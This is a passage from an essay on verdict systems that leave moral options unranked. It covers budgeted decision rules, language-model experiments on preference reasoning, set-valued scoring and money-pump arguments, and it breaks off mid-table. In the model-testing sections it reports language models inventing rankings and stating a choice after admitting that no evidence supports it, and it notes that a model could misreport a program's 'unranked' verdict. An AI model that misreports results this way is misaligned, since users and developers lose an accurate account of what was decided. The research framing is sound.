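Returning a set, however, helps little when nearly every option survives. Nakharutai, Destercke and Troffaes (2024), in *Regret-Based Budgeted Decision Rules Under Severe Uncertainty*, give an example with eight options, all of them maximal, so the maximality rule eliminates none of them. They propose rules that return at most k options, where the user or the developer sets k in advance.

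The rules start from the largest lead that one option can have over another at any admissible weighting. For the employee these are as follows, leaving out Silence because it never leads:

| Option kept | Largest lead of Report | Largest lead of Talk | Largest lead of Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report | – | 10 | 6.5 |
| Talk | 6 | – | 1.5 |
| Advice | 4.5 | 3.5 | – |

With k = 1, the rule returns Advice, which no other option can beat by more than 4.5 points. With k = 2, the *maximin* version calculates the most by which each omitted option can beat the kept option closest to it, then chooses the pair for which the largest such gap is smallest. If Report and Talk are kept, the gap is 1.5 points, because Advice can beat Talk by at most that much. The gap is 4.5 for Talk and Advice, and 3.5 for Report and Advice. The rule therefore returns Report and Talk, which leaves out Advice, the best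 single option.

Nakharutai and colleagues found the same pattern in their own example, so a program can't build the set by picking the best option and then adding the next best. In 500 simulated problems with 20 options, this shortcut found the right pair only about a third of the time.

Their *minimax* version is stricter. The user must commit to one kept option before knowing which omitted option it will be compared with, so the other kept options help only because they are no longer among the omitted ones. In the employee's case it also returns Report and Talk, but the versions can differ. With the eight maximal options, each a prediction of three yes-or-no labels, the minimax pair disagreed on all three labels, while the maximin pair disagreed only on the most uncertain one.

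In the simulations, maximality kept six of the 20 options. When the rules had to return five, the maximin version returned only maximal options every time, while the minimax version did so in 57 percent of cases. Nakharutai and colleagues therefore recommend the maximin version where it is feasible to compute. Finding the best set is computationally hard for long lists, but with 20 options a program can check all 1,140 sets of three.

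A cap on the number of options returned can drop an option that the other rules would keep. Maximality drops Silence because Talk is better at every admissible weighting, whereas a cap of two drops Advice even though it beats Report at some weightings and Talk at others. The verdict should make this difference clear, for example with a note that one more option remains open. Otherwise the employee will assume that the system found something wrong with asking for advice.

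A simpler way to shorten the list is to score each surviving option separately, such as by its share of weights, and return the top few. Nakharutai and colleagues warn that this ignores how similar the options are. Suppose a language model replaces Talk with three slightly different ways of talking to the friend, each best at about a third of the weights where Talk was best. Each then has a share of about 21 percent, and Report comes first with 37.5 percent. The regret-based rules are less affected by this, because any one way of talking always scores close to the other two, so keeping one is enough to represent all three.

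## Do language models recognise and report options that cannot be ranked?

The easiest way to build a verdict system is to describe the case to a language model and ask for a judgment. The model then has to produce the value scores, apply a rule such as dominance or unanimity to them, and state the result. A mistake at any of these steps can keep it from giving the verdict that Report and Talk are unranked, and most experiments test only one step.

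### Bundles that a ranking does not settle

The clearest evidence is about applying the rule. In *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026) tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open-weight model OSS-120B, querying each model 30 times on each type of question. They paired questions whose answers follow from the stated preferences with similar questions whose answers do not.

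In one task, the model is given a person's ranking of 50 items and has to identify which of two bundles that person prefers. Suppose the person likes sushi best, then pizza, soup and salad. Sushi and soup together are better than pizza and salad, because the person prefers sushi to pizza and soup to salad. But the ranking doesn't settle whether sushi and salad are better than pizza and soup, because it doesn't show how much better each dish is than the next. For bundles of equal size, this is Pareto dominance, except that the bundles are compared best item against best item, second-best against second-best and so on, instead of value by value.

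When one bundle dominated the other, the models answered correctly every time in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and ranking type, and 85 percent of the time in the twelfth. When neither dominated, the correct answer was "can't decide". The table shows the percentage of these cases in which each model gave that answer.

| Model | Complete ranking | Incomplete ranking | Ranking with ties |
|---|---|---|---|
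| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| OSS-120B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| GPT-5.2 | 17 | 7 | 10 |

Nearly all the wrong answers followed the same rule, which is to compare the best item in each bundle, and the next-best only if the best are tied. This rule is called *lexicographic* because it works like alphabetical order. The models applied it even when one bundle held a single highly ranked item and the other held many lower ones, sometimes 20 or more.

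Each model applied the rule without stating it in 70 to 100 percent of its answers. When Hosseini and colleagues also accepted answers that stated the rule as an assumption, accuracy rose by at most 17 percentage points, and the best model reached 23 percent. Describing the ranking as a person's taste in food made almost no difference to the two models that the team tested this way.

A model that treated the employee's case like this might take honesty as the most important value and choose Report because it leads 90 to 60 on honesty, however badly it scores on care. The employee would get a clear verdict and no sign that the values conflict.

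These tasks test reasoning about given preferences, not moral judgment. The person with the ranked dishes may well have a definite but unstated preference between the bundles, whereas the thoughtful judge has nothing left to state about Report and Talk. Still, a model that applies dominance to value scores must also detect when neither option is better in every respect. Models released since these tests may do so more often.

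### Inventing an answer and giving up too early

In another task, the models saw up to 150 statements that one item is preferred to another, covering up to 100 items. To tell whether a is preferred to b, a model has to look for a chain of statements that links them. A pair with no chain in either direction is unranked. The table gives the percentage of correct answers with 150 statements, for pairs linked by a chain of length nine and for pairs without a chain. "With choice" means the model picked from a list that included "not enough information to decide".

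| Model | Chain, open question | Chain, with choice | No chain, open question | No chain, with choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 | 100 | 50 | 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | 33 | 0 | 100 |
| OSS-120B | 23 | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-5.2 | 17 | 10 | 97 | 100 |

When asked an open question, Claude ranked every unranked pair, usually by counting how many other items each of the two beat or lost to, which doesn't show how the two compare. Gemini sometimes assumed that the question contained a typo. GPT-5.2 and OSS-120B instead declared linked pairs unranked because they stopped searching too soon.

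When "not enough information" was offered as an answer, all four models were right about every unranked pair, but Claude also chose it for many pairs that did have an answer. GPT-5.2 and OSS-120B come close to the scores of a program that always gives that answer, which would be 0 on linked pairs and 100 on unranked ones. Their high scores on unranked pairs are therefore weak evidence that they recognise such pairs.

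Missed chains matter less than invented answers for a verdict system, because all four models found every chain of length three and comparing four options seldom requires a longer one.

### Warnings and worked examples

Hosseini and colleagues also tried to correct the models' answers on bundles by adding warnings to the prompt. A general warning told the model not to assume an answer that the preferences might not imply, and a specific warning described the structure of the problem. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for two of the models.

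| Prompt | GPT-5.2, ranked | GPT-5.2, unranked | OSS-120B, ranked | OSS-120B, unranked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| "Not enough information" as a choice | 97 | 0 | 83 | 37 |
| General warning | 43 | 80 | 73 | 63 |
| Specific warning | 73 | 27 | 27 | 93 |
| Worked examples | 93 | 10 | 97 | 83 |

The extra choice, which worked well for chains, did not help GPT-5.2 here. The general warning helped it with unranked bundles, but with that warning it got more than half of the ranked ones wrong. Hosseini and colleagues conclude that prompts only move a model between committing too often and abstaining too often.

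OSS-120B is close to an exception when it is given worked examples, but the team objects that examples of one problem do not help with another. On questions about an item missing from a ranking, examples of the same problem raised three models' scores from 0 to between 83 and 97 percent, while examples of a different problem left all three at 0. Users don't know in advance which kind of gap their question contains, so they can't supply the matching example.

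This objection is weaker for a verdict system, because its developer knows which rule the model must apply and can write examples for it. Even so, GPT-5.2 barely improved with examples of either kind.

### Moral cases with a way to hold back

In moral cases, a model may have a view about the options, or about whether anyone should choose between them. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) asked language models which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. The models, which ranged from GPT-4o to Gemini 2.5 Pro, are no longer current.

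When one patient did better on every attribute, the models reliably chose that patient, as nearly all people did. Their choices differed more from people's when the attributes conflicted. Some of the models' choices again looked lexicographic. Both DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, and Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.0 Flash always chose the lighter drinker, whatever the other attributes.

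The team then added the option of flipping a coin. People used it across the scenarios, but the models rarely did. The team also tried replacing it with "both patients deserve the kidney", "neither patient deserves the kidney", "both patients are too similar" or "I need more information", which made little difference. None of these options means that the patients cannot be ranked. The last two describe near-equality and ignorance, and a model might reject a coin flip on the grounds that a patient's life should not depend on one.

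Fine-tuning made four smaller models use the coin flip more often. The team trained them on 3,960 decisions by 132 people, then compared their answers with other decisions by the same people. More than 60 percent of the models' coin flips came in cases where the person had chosen a patient, and the models missed more than 75 percent of the cases where the person had flipped. Part of this mismatch was unavoidable because the input described the patients but not the person making the decision, so no single answer could match two people who treated the same pair differently.

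*Mind the Gap* (2026) reports a very different result for 24 models that could answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends". When asked directly for their preferences, the models gave one of these neutral answers in 48.2 to 100 percent of cases. In scenarios that tested preferences through choices, Llama 3.1 and Llama 4 mostly chose one option, while variants of Mistral 3 8B were neutral nearly every time.

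The wording probably explains much of the contrast with the kidney study. "Depends" is a defensible answer to almost any question about values, while a coin flip commits the model to a way of choosing. A model that always answers "Depends" recognises hard choices no better than one that never gives that answer. A test of recognition therefore needs clear cases as well as hard ones, and has to count abstentions on the clear cases as errors.

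### One label or every reasonable label

To check a model's judgment that two options are unranked, a developer needs human judgments of the same kind. Labelled data rarely contains them, because raters usually have to pick one label. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) compares this *forced choice* with *response-set elicitation*, in which raters mark every label they consider reasonable.

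The two methods give different information whenever there are more possible sets of labels than labels. A rater who must choose one label for whether a comment is toxic has two options, yes and no, while a rater who marks every reasonable label has three: yes alone, no alone, or both. Adding a "maybe" label removes this difference if raters always use it when both yes and no seem reasonable.

Guerdan and colleagues describe how a forced choice comes about with the equation

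O = F(Eθ).

Here θ gives the share of raters who would mark each set after careful thought. The matrix E allows for lapses of attention, and Eθ is the share who actually mark each set. The matrix F gives the chance that someone who marked a given set picks each label when forced to choose one. O is the resulting distribution of labels in the dataset.

Take two invented comments, and suppose that nobody makes a mistake. For one comment, 30 percent of raters would mark only "toxic", 30 percent only "not toxic", and 40 percent both. If three quarters of those who would mark both choose "toxic" when forced, the share of "toxic" labels is

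0.3 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.6.

For the other comment, 60 percent would mark only "toxic" and 40 percent only "not toxic". If raters had to choose one label, 60 percent would choose "toxic" for each comment. The response sets show that 70 percent of raters accept each label for the first comment, while nobody accepts both labels for the second. Guerdan and colleagues prove that one can also recover θ from O, but only by knowing how often a rater who chose "toxic" would have marked both labels. Forced choices alone don't provide that information, so at least some raters have to mark response sets.

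Forcing raters to choose one label can also make the wrong judge model look best. Suppose that 60 of 100 comments have one reasonable label and 40 have two, and that human raters label all 40 "toxic" when they must choose one.

| Judge | Behaviour | Agreement on forced choices | Agreement on response sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | marks the same sets as the raters, but picks "not toxic" for the 40 when forced | 60% | 100% |
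| B | labels the 40 "toxic", never marks both, and mislabels 6 of the other 60 | 94% | 54% |

A developer who validates with forced choices would select B, although A interprets every comment exactly as the raters do and differs from them only in how it settles the cases they consider open.

Guerdan and colleagues found the same problem with real models. They had five commercial language models rate the toxicity of a system's outputs, using data from Civil Comments, a collection of online comments. Common validation methods selected a judge that performed 34 percent worse than the one selected by a method that allows for several reasonable labels. The models rated toxicity rather than choosing between options, but any verdict system validated on forced choices runs the same risk.

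The equation assumes that raters who mark the same set for an item are equally likely to pick any given label when forced to pick one. This is doubtful for moral questions. A strict manager and a loyal friend may both find reporting and talking reasonable, but if forced to choose, the manager may usually pick reporting and the friend talking.

Response sets fit Rabinowicz's model of permissible preferences well. A rater could mark "prefer Report" and "prefer Talk" as reasonable without marking "indifferent", a distinction that is lost with a single "tie" label. However, a rater may mark both preferences because the description leaves out something important, such as whether the friend has done this before. The form would need a separate question about whether more information would settle the choice.

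### Can uncertainty stand in for an unranked verdict?

A developer might skip the labels and use the model's own uncertainty instead. The usual measure is *entropy*, as in the tests of Kaleido. For two answers with probabilities p and 1 − p, it is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

The entropy is 1 bit for an even split and about 0.47 bits for a 90 to 10 split. The system could then call a pair unranked whenever the entropy exceeds some threshold.

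Wang, who proposed the ensemble of reward models, argues that this cannot work, because a tie, a missing fact and incommensurability can all produce an even split.

Entropy can also be low when a choice is hard. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026), older models such as Llama 2 7B Chat often gave an action a probability between 0.25 and 0.75. Newer and larger models, including GPT-5.1, mostly gave probabilities near 0 or 1. The paper suggests that this is likely because training on human preferences penalises non-committal answers. If so, a model's confidence about reporting the friend may reflect raters' preferences more than how the values compare.

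Across all scenarios where the kidney study's team compared models with people, 17.3 percent of people's answers went against the majority human choice, compared with between 0.2 and 6.2 percent of the models' answers. The human figure combines disagreement between people with doubt within one person, so a single model's entropy shouldn't be expected to match it. But it suggests that entropy would miss many cases that divide people. High entropy is a reason to look at a case again, but we can't infer from low entropy that the options can be ranked.

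Wang also doubts that human labels could teach a model to distinguish incommensurability from equality and uncertainty. Records of what people chose rarely show whether they were indifferent, unsure or facing incommensurable options. Offering "incommensurable" as an answer alongside "equal" assumes that respondents can make the distinction, which takes conceptual training that few people have. A panel of experts could make it, but a small panel would not represent the public. A model that learned to predict such labels would be predicting how people respond, which Wang considers very different from deliberating about the options.

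The problem with untrained respondents may be easier to solve than Wang suggests. Respondents don't need the concept of incommensurability to say whether Report or Talk is better, whether Report with help is better than Report, and whether Report with help is better than Talk. If they can also answer "neither", the researcher can work out whether they treated Report and Talk as equal.

### What a small-improvement experiment could show

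A researcher can ask a model the same questions, make it choose one option each time, and repeat every comparison to count the choices. The table gives the percentage of times we would expect the model to choose the first option in each pair under three explanations.

| Comparison | Equally good | Unsure of the right weights | Incommensurable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report against Talk | 50 | about 50 | about 50 |
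| Report with help against Report | near 100 | near 100 | near 100 |
| Report with help against Talk | near 100 | about 50 | about 50 |

The experiment therefore answers part of Wang's objection, because it distinguishes a tie from the other two explanations, which a single entropy figure for Report and Talk could not do.

If the scorer is noisy, a small improvement would raise the percentage only slightly even after a tie, so the test also compares Report with help against plain Report. At c = 0.375, Report with help leads both Report and Talk by 3.75 points. If the chance of a choice depended only on the lead, the model would choose Report with help equally often in both comparisons. Choosing it nearly 100 percent of the time over Report but about 50 percent of the time over Talk would rule that out.

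The comparison with plain Report also exposes a preference for whichever option comes first. A model that always picks the first option will choose each option half the time when the researcher swaps the order, with or without an improvement. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports near-perfect completeness for most models in choices between investment portfolios, but nearly all the open-weight models tested favoured the first option on the menu to some degree.

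The experiment cannot separate ignorance from incommensurability. The researcher can add facts about the friend, and if the choices then settle, information was missing. But a model cannot learn from further facts about the case how much care should count. Wang holds that choices alone can never establish incommensurability, because the concept depends on reflection about reasons. The objection is correct on this narrower point.

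Results from *Incoherent Values?* (2026) suggest that models may fail the test at an earlier stage. The experiment varied options in steps and asked models to compare them. The models chose decisively, with probabilities near 0 or 1, but their choices were inconsistent with one another across the steps. For example, a model could strongly prefer step 5 to step 3 and still prefer step 4 to step 5. The small-improvement test requires a judge who recognises the improvement. If a model doesn't reliably choose Report with help over Report, we can learn little from its choice between Report with help and Talk.

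### Letting code make the comparison

A verdict system can have the model score each option on each value and have an ordinary program apply the rule. The program finds all the unranked pairs that the scores and weights imply, because it checks for them explicitly and applies no other rule.

The developer has to write that program, or at least check it. When Hosseini and colleagues let models write and run code, errors caused by the length of the rankings disappeared, but the answers on unranked bundles were always wrong because the models had built their lexicographic assumption into the program. But when the same models wrote code to match people with partners or houses, they often included a check for whether any solution existed.

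Code cannot correct errors in the scores. The table shows how often the unanimity rule would still give the right result if each score had an independent random error with a standard deviation of five points and the weight on care lay between 0.3 and 0.5.

| Pair | Right result | How often the program gives it |
|---|---|---|
| Report, Silence | Report is better | 99.8% |
| Report, Talk | unranked | 92% |
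| Report, Advice | unranked | 80% |
| Talk, Advice | unranked | 43% |

Talk and Advice are so close that errors usually push one of them ahead across the whole range, and the program then reports a ranking that does not exist. Averaging four independent scorings would raise the last figure to just over 70 percent. An error that shifts every option's honesty score by the same amount cancels out of every comparison. But if the model consistently overrates reporting, for example, neither averaging nor subtraction removes the error.

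Real scores may be much less stable than this. *VALUEFLOW* (2026) collected ratings from −10 to 10 for how strongly texts express various values. Different models gave the same text ratings ranging from strongly negative to positive, and small changes in context also changed the ratings. Rankings of the texts varied less and agreed better with human labels.

Pareto dominance and ELECTRE's concordance test need only the order of the options on each value. A developer could ask the model for that order, much as Buyl and colleagues asked GPT-4o which of two answers each principle favoured. Interval weights and vetoes need the size of the gaps between options, which models judge less reliably.

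The program also takes the list of values and the admissible weights as given, so if either is wrong, its output may be wrong even though it applies its rule correctly.

The model can still misreport the result when it explains it to the user. In 40 percent of the cases where Gemini invented an answer to an unranked pair, it acknowledged that no chain linked the items but chose one anyway. Claude did this in 13 percent of such cases. A model that receives "Report and Talk are unranked" from a program could likewise end its explanation by recommending Talk. It is safer for the program to write the verdict in a fixed sentence and for the model to add only the reasons on each side. A further check can reject any explanation that favours one of the unranked options.

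## What does leaving options unranked cost, and when should the system ask or hand over?

It may be accurate to leave Report and Talk unranked, but the employee still has to decide what to do about her friend. Some methods leave her in this position more often than others. The table compares the methods on the original four options. Its last column shows whether each method matches the judge's three verdicts: neither Report nor Talk is better, Report with help is better than Report, and neither Report with help nor Talk is better.

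| Method | Pairs ranked | Options returned | Judge's three verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto dominance | 1 of 6 | Report, Talk, Advice | yes |
| Care's weight from 0.3 to 0.5 | 3 of 6 | Report, Talk, Advice | yes |
| Two outlooks (truthfulness, treatment of others) | 4 of 6 | Report, Talk | yes |
| ELECTRE I, equal weights, veto above 40 points | 5 of 6, not transitively | Report, Talk | no |
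| PROMETHEE I, equal weights, leads over 15 points | 5 of 6 | Report, Talk | no |
| One weighting, c = 0.4 | 6 of 6 | Talk | no |

For the range of weights, the table uses maximality. E-admissibility would also drop Advice.

The three methods that rank the most pairs all fail the small-improvement test. PROMETHEE fails because adding help raises care by only ten points, which is below PROMETHEE's threshold, so Report and Report with help tie. ELECTRE passes if we lower the veto threshold to 39 and check dominance separately, but then Report no longer outranks Silence and the method ranks only four pairs.

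Decisiveness alone is therefore a poor measure of a method. A program that ranked the options alphabetically would order all six pairs and recommend Advice. A useful measure must also account for whether the answers are correct.

### Scoring an answer that names several options

Machine learning researchers have such measures for classifiers that can return several labels. The simplest is *discounted accuracy*, which is 1 divided by the number of labels returned if the right label is among them, and 0 otherwise.

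Suppose one doctor guesses at random between two equally likely diseases and another always names both. Each has an expected discounted accuracy of 1/2 per visit, as *Credal Model Averaging for classification* (2014) says of its own pair of doctors. But the second doctor never misleads a patient, which seems worth something, so the paper gives a pair that includes the right label a score between 0.65 and 0.8, while a single correct label still scores 1. *Credal Classification based on AODE and compression coefficients* (2012) explains that the average score of a classifier that always returns one label is its accuracy, so it can be compared directly with a classifier that sometimes returns several.

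Tran, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Compact set-valued deep ensembling in multi-class classification*, give a common formula for sets of any size. If a set of n options contains the right one, its score is

(θ + (1 − θ)/n) × 1/n.

The number θ expresses how much the user values caution.

| Options returned, including the right one | θ = 1 | θ = 1.6 | θ = 2.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
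| 2 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.48 |

Suppose Talk has a 60 percent chance of being right and Report has a 40 percent chance. Returning Talk alone gives an expected score of 0.6. Returning both options gives 0.5 at θ = 1 and 0.65 at θ = 1.6, so only the more cautious user, with θ = 1.6, should get both. A program that always returns all four options is never wrong, but it averages only 0.36 per case at θ = 1.6.

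The right θ depends on the user, who is unlikely to know it. *How Much Imprecision is Enough Imprecision in my Classifier?* (Lopes de Souza, Destercke and Imoussaten, 2026) proposes finding it by showing the user the results of two classifiers and asking which they prefer. Suppose one system always names a single option and is right in 80 of 100 cases. A more cautious system names the right option alone in 65 cases and as part of a pair in 20. The two score equally when a correct pair is worth 0.75, which corresponds to θ = 2. Sensible values of θ run from 1 to 3, since above 3 a correct pair would score higher than a single correct answer. The user's choice between the two systems therefore halves the range.

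Counting the options in a set ignores what they are. Lopes de Souza and colleagues note that if the right label is "car", a user might prefer a set of three vehicles to a set containing a car and an animal. The size of an error can matter too. Tran and colleagues imagine a crop-inspecting drone that names the wrong disease but still calls in the right plant expert, and they develop scores that give partial credit in such cases. For the employee, recommending Talk when Report is right would presumably be a smaller error than recommending Silence.

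All these scores assume that exactly one option is right. If Report and Talk are truly unranked, the right answer is the pair, and a system that returns only Talk should lose marks. An alternative score divides the number of options in both the answer and the correct set by the number in either. The pair then scores 1, all three active options score 2/3, Talk alone scores 1/2 and Silence scores 0. The correct sets would have to come from people who mark every option they find reasonable.

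### A series of correct answers can end badly

Suppose the employee plans to report her friend and help with the repayment. She asks whether she should talk to the friend instead, and the system replies that either is acceptable, so she switches to that plan. A week later, no longer thinking about the repayment, she asks whether to talk or just report. The system again replies that either is acceptable, and she reports her friend without offering to help. This is ten points worse on care than her original plan and no better on anything else.

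Further switches can make the loss much larger. With care's weight between 0.3 and 0.5, Report (90/30/80) is unranked against a clumsy talk that scores 51/71/41, and the clumsy talk is unranked against a botched report that scores 76/16/66. A system that makes both switches ends up 14 points lower on every value, and the ranking does not rule out further losses. This cannot happen with a single weighting if the system switches only to options whose total is at least as high.

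Philosophers call such a sequence a *money pump*, because a trader could use one to take someone's money and give nothing in return. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) uses them to argue that rational preferences must be complete. He concedes that the employee's first sequence doesn't force her into anything, since she could have stayed with Talk, so his argument needs two stages.

The first stage establishes a rule of caution. Gustafsson assumes that it is irrational to end with Report when Report with help was available, and that an irrational sequence must contain an irrational choice. The second choice cannot be the irrational one, because by then Report with help is gone and neither remaining option is better than the other. So it was irrational to give up Report with help. This holds even if she would have stayed with Talk, because whether a choice is rational cannot depend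 on what happens later. She should therefore never give up an option for a later choice that might leave her with a worse version of it and cannot leave her with anything better.

The second stage turns this caution against her. We need two more options, Report with some help (90/35/80) and Late talk (60/75/50). Suppose the employee knows that she will face these decisions in order:

1. Take Report with some help, or go on.
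2. Take Report, or go on.
3. Take Talk, or go on.
4. Choose between Report with help and Late talk.

She reasons backwards from step 4, where she might choose either option because they are unranked. At step 3, going on might leave her with Late talk, which is worse than Talk, and could not lead to anything better than Talk. So, being cautious, she would take Talk. At step 2 she is in effect choosing between Report and Talk, and might choose either. At step 1, going on might leave her with Report, which is worse than Report with some help, and could not lead to anything better. So she takes Report with some help, although she could have had Report with help by declining three offers.

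### Remembering what was turned down

*There are no coherence theorems*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, replies that a person with incomplete preferences can avoid the trap by never choosing an option that is worse than one she has already turned down. In the first sequence, someone who has turned down Report with help will not choose Report. In the second, the policy rules out Late talk at step 4, because she has turned down Talk. It also rules out Report at step 2 after she has turned down Report with some help. If she declines the first offer, she ends with Talk or Report with help, and neither is worse than anything she gave up.

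The policy never requires her to choose the worse of two options. If it excludes Talk because Talk is worse than something she refused, it also excludes everything worse than Talk, since "worse than" is transitive. The policy might still exclude every remaining option, but the post shows that this cannot happen if she knows all the offers in advance and reasons backwards.

Gustafsson would object that a refused option is a sunk cost. Once Report with help is gone, he argues, only her preferences between the remaining options should guide her. But people usually call something a sunk-cost mistake when attachment to the past makes someone choose a worse option. Here neither remaining option is better, so she loses nothing by basing her choice on what she already refused.

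She could also make a plan, such as "if I switch to talking, I will not go on to report", and stick to it. Gustafsson answers that merely expecting to follow a plan does not undermine his argument, which does not depend on what she expects. He accepts that the argument would fail if breaking the plan were irrational, but that claim conflicts with his assumption that only the remaining options matter. The dispute is therefore about whether that assumption is true.

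A stricter policy is to switch only to something better. This prevents the decline from Report with help to Report, but *Why not subagents* points out that it can also block improvements. Suppose the employee starts with Report and could switch first to Talk and then to Report with help. Under this policy she never takes the first step, because Talk is not better than Report, so she misses Report with help. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* has theorems that support the more general claim that incomplete preferences don't have to lead anyone to a needlessly worse result.

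I think these replies succeed against the claim that rational preferences must be complete. But they rely on memory or a plan, and a verdict system that answers each query separately has neither. To follow the first policy, it would have to store the options the employee turned down and recognise that "report him and help him sort it out" is one of them. It would also have to score them consistently, because if a second session gave Report 92 for honesty instead of 90, Report with help would no longer dominate it.

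A simpler remedy is to ask the employee what she was planning before and whether she can still do it. If she can, the system adds Report with help to the list and removes Report, because Report with help dominates it. The system needs no record of the earlier session.

If the old plan is no longer possible, the system should usually forget it. Suppose the friend unexpectedly refuses both help and conversation, leaving Report and Advice as the only active options. The policy would exclude Report because the employee once turned down a better version of it, but would keep Advice, which is unranked against that better version. The sunk-cost objection is convincing here, because the earlier plan is irrelevant to which of the two she should choose now, and she could not have foreseen the friend's refusal.

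A plan needs less memory, because the system can include it in its first answer: "If you give up reporting with help, don't go back to reporting without it." The system should also not call either option "acceptable" after comparing only two, because it has shown only that neither ranks above the other, and a third option may rank above one of them.

### Choosing the next question

The system can ask the employee for more information instead of leaving three options open. If care's weight is between 0.3 and 0.5, it only needs to ask whether the weight is above or below 0.375, where the best option changes from Report to Talk. The table compares this question with two others.

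| Is care's weight above or below … | Options left if below | Options left if above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.36 | Report | Report, Talk |
| 0.375 | Report | Talk |
| 0.4 | Report, Talk, Advice | Talk |

Asking about 0.4 halves the range, as in the procedure for finding θ, but it may leave all three options open. Halving makes sense for learning the number itself, but the aim here is to choose an option. For each question it could ask, the program should therefore apply the ranking rule again under each possible reply and count the options that remain. It can then ask the question that leaves the fewest options in the worst case.

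The answer about 0.375 decides between Report and Talk even if honesty and fairness have different weights. Report leads Talk by 30 points on each, so only their combined weight matters. But if the weights differ, Advice may remain an option, and the system may have to ask a second question.

Few people could say whether their weight for care is above 0.375, so the system has to put the question another way. If honesty and fairness have equal weights, a weight of 0.375 makes care count 1.2 times as much as honesty. Suppose telling a friend that a clumsy speech went well scores 20 points higher on care than the truth and 24 points lower on honesty. Someone who would tell this white lie gives care a weight of at least 0.375, but she may weigh honesty differently when company money is involved. The system could avoid this problem by asking whether 50 points of care outweigh 30 points each of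 honesty and fairness, but that would only restate the choice between Report and Talk in numbers.

A question about the facts may work better. Report scores 30 on care because reporting is likely to hurt the friend badly. If the employee finds out that the company gives only a warning for a first offence, the score might rise to 55. Report would then beat Talk at every weight from 0.3 to 0.5, so she wouldn't have to say how much care counts. The system should ask about facts before it asks about weights, at least when she can find out the answer.

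If the employee has no settled view about the weights, she may invent an answer because the system asks for one. The system would then present her guess as a judgment about care. It should at least accept "I can't say", an answer that Flanigan and Si found useful for learning weights in their simulations. It can also ask the same question in different forms and ignore the answers if they conflict. This check is weak because someone who guesses at random will answer two such questions consistently half the time, and three a quarter of the time.

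The system should also be careful about using her answer in later cases, because a choice may not reflect a preference. If the employee says "Talk" just to end the questions, permanently raising the lower bound for care to 0.375 would misrepresent her preferences.

### Leaving hard choices to people

Chang doubts that more information could always settle such a case. In *Human in the Loop!*, she proposes that machines should recognise hard choices, meaning choices between options on a par, and seek human input when they find one. The machine would then need "on a par" as a fourth possible result, besides better, worse and equal.

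She thinks it is always "intrinsically" permissible to choose arbitrarily when you don't know which option is better, when the options cannot be compared, or when a vague concept leaves the matter undecided. She means that the relation between the options permits it, regardless of other reasons such as saving time. In a hard choice, by contrast, she says flipping a coin is never intrinsically permissible.

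Cheng's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium* reports a February 2025 talk in Oxford in which Chang explained what she thinks people should do instead. They can *commit* to an option by putting themselves behind one of its features, which makes the option more valuable. If you commit to Harry, you make him the best person for you to spend your life with. Or they can *drift*, which means choosing Harry intentionally without committing to him, so that he remains on a par with Tom and Dick. A machine may predict which commitment you would make, but Chang holds that it cannot make it for you. If it acts on a commitment you never made, its values no longer match yours.

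We can express the difference with weights. If the employee commits to giving friends a chance to put things right, her weight range for care might shrink from 0.3–0.5 to 0.375–0.5, which would affect later cases too. If she drifts into talking to the friend, she does the same thing this time, but her range doesn't change. A system that learns from her therefore has to ask whether she has changed her priorities or only made a choice.

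The proposal explains why predicting the employee's answer is a poor substitute for asking her. But the rule about coin flips depends on distinguishing parity from incomparability, vagueness and ignorance, and no test so far can do this reliably. The rule also seems too strict for small matters. According to Cheng, Chang counts the choice between cereal and a doughnut as a hard choice, yet few people would object to settling it with a coin flip. Chang can reply that saving time is an extrinsic reason to flip the coin. If so, whether a coin flip is appropriate depends in practice on the stakes and the time available, as well as on the relation between the options.

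Wang makes a similar distinction. Choosing arbitrarily seems entirely appropriate between holidays in Lisbon and Barcelona, but wrong for the student in Jean-Paul Sartre's example, who must either join the Free French or stay with his mother. Wang also argues that handing every hard choice to a person would often defeat the purpose of delegating. A self-driving car may face many hard choices on one journey, and returning each one to the driver would be dangerous. Handover works better when choices are infrequent and can wait.

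### Resolving a choice or just picking

Even a machine that reliably recognised hard choices would still face what Wang calls the Resolution Problem. To *resolve* a hard choice is to form a preference through deliberation after having none. A program can easily pick an option at random or return to a single set of weights, but neither resolves the choice, because it remains as hard as before.

People can resolve hard choices by reconsidering their aims and changing their priorities. Wang claims that no known technology lets AI agents do the same. Some systems can modify their own reward functions to a limited extent, but they follow learning rules that people designed for human purposes. Wang admits that the claim rests on expert opinion and that it is hard to prove no such technology exists.

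A language model that recommends talking to the friend after longer reasoning may not have resolved the employee's case. A developer can check whether its priorities have changed by giving it related cases. If it recommends Talk now but Report when the same case is reworded, it has only picked an option without resolving the case. Consistent answers would not prove that it resolved the case, because a fixed weight of 0.4 produces them without any deliberation.

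It is also unclear whether we should want machines to resolve hard choices. An agent that can revise its own objectives may adopt ones we don't share, and its decisions would become harder to explain. Perhaps people should also make some trade-offs themselves, even if a machine could make them. But Wang observes that when an agent picks at random, its choice doesn't reflect its internal state. If we ever wanted to hold AI agents accountable for hard choices, which Wang calls a big "if", the agents would have to resolve those choices themselves.

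The problem is smaller for a system that only gives advice. The employee makes the final decision, so the system can let her choose between the unranked options.

### Default, random pick, question or handover

When options remain unranked, a verdict system has four practical responses. A *disclosed default* recommends one option and states the rule that selected it.

| Response | Suits | Main risk |
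|---|---|---|
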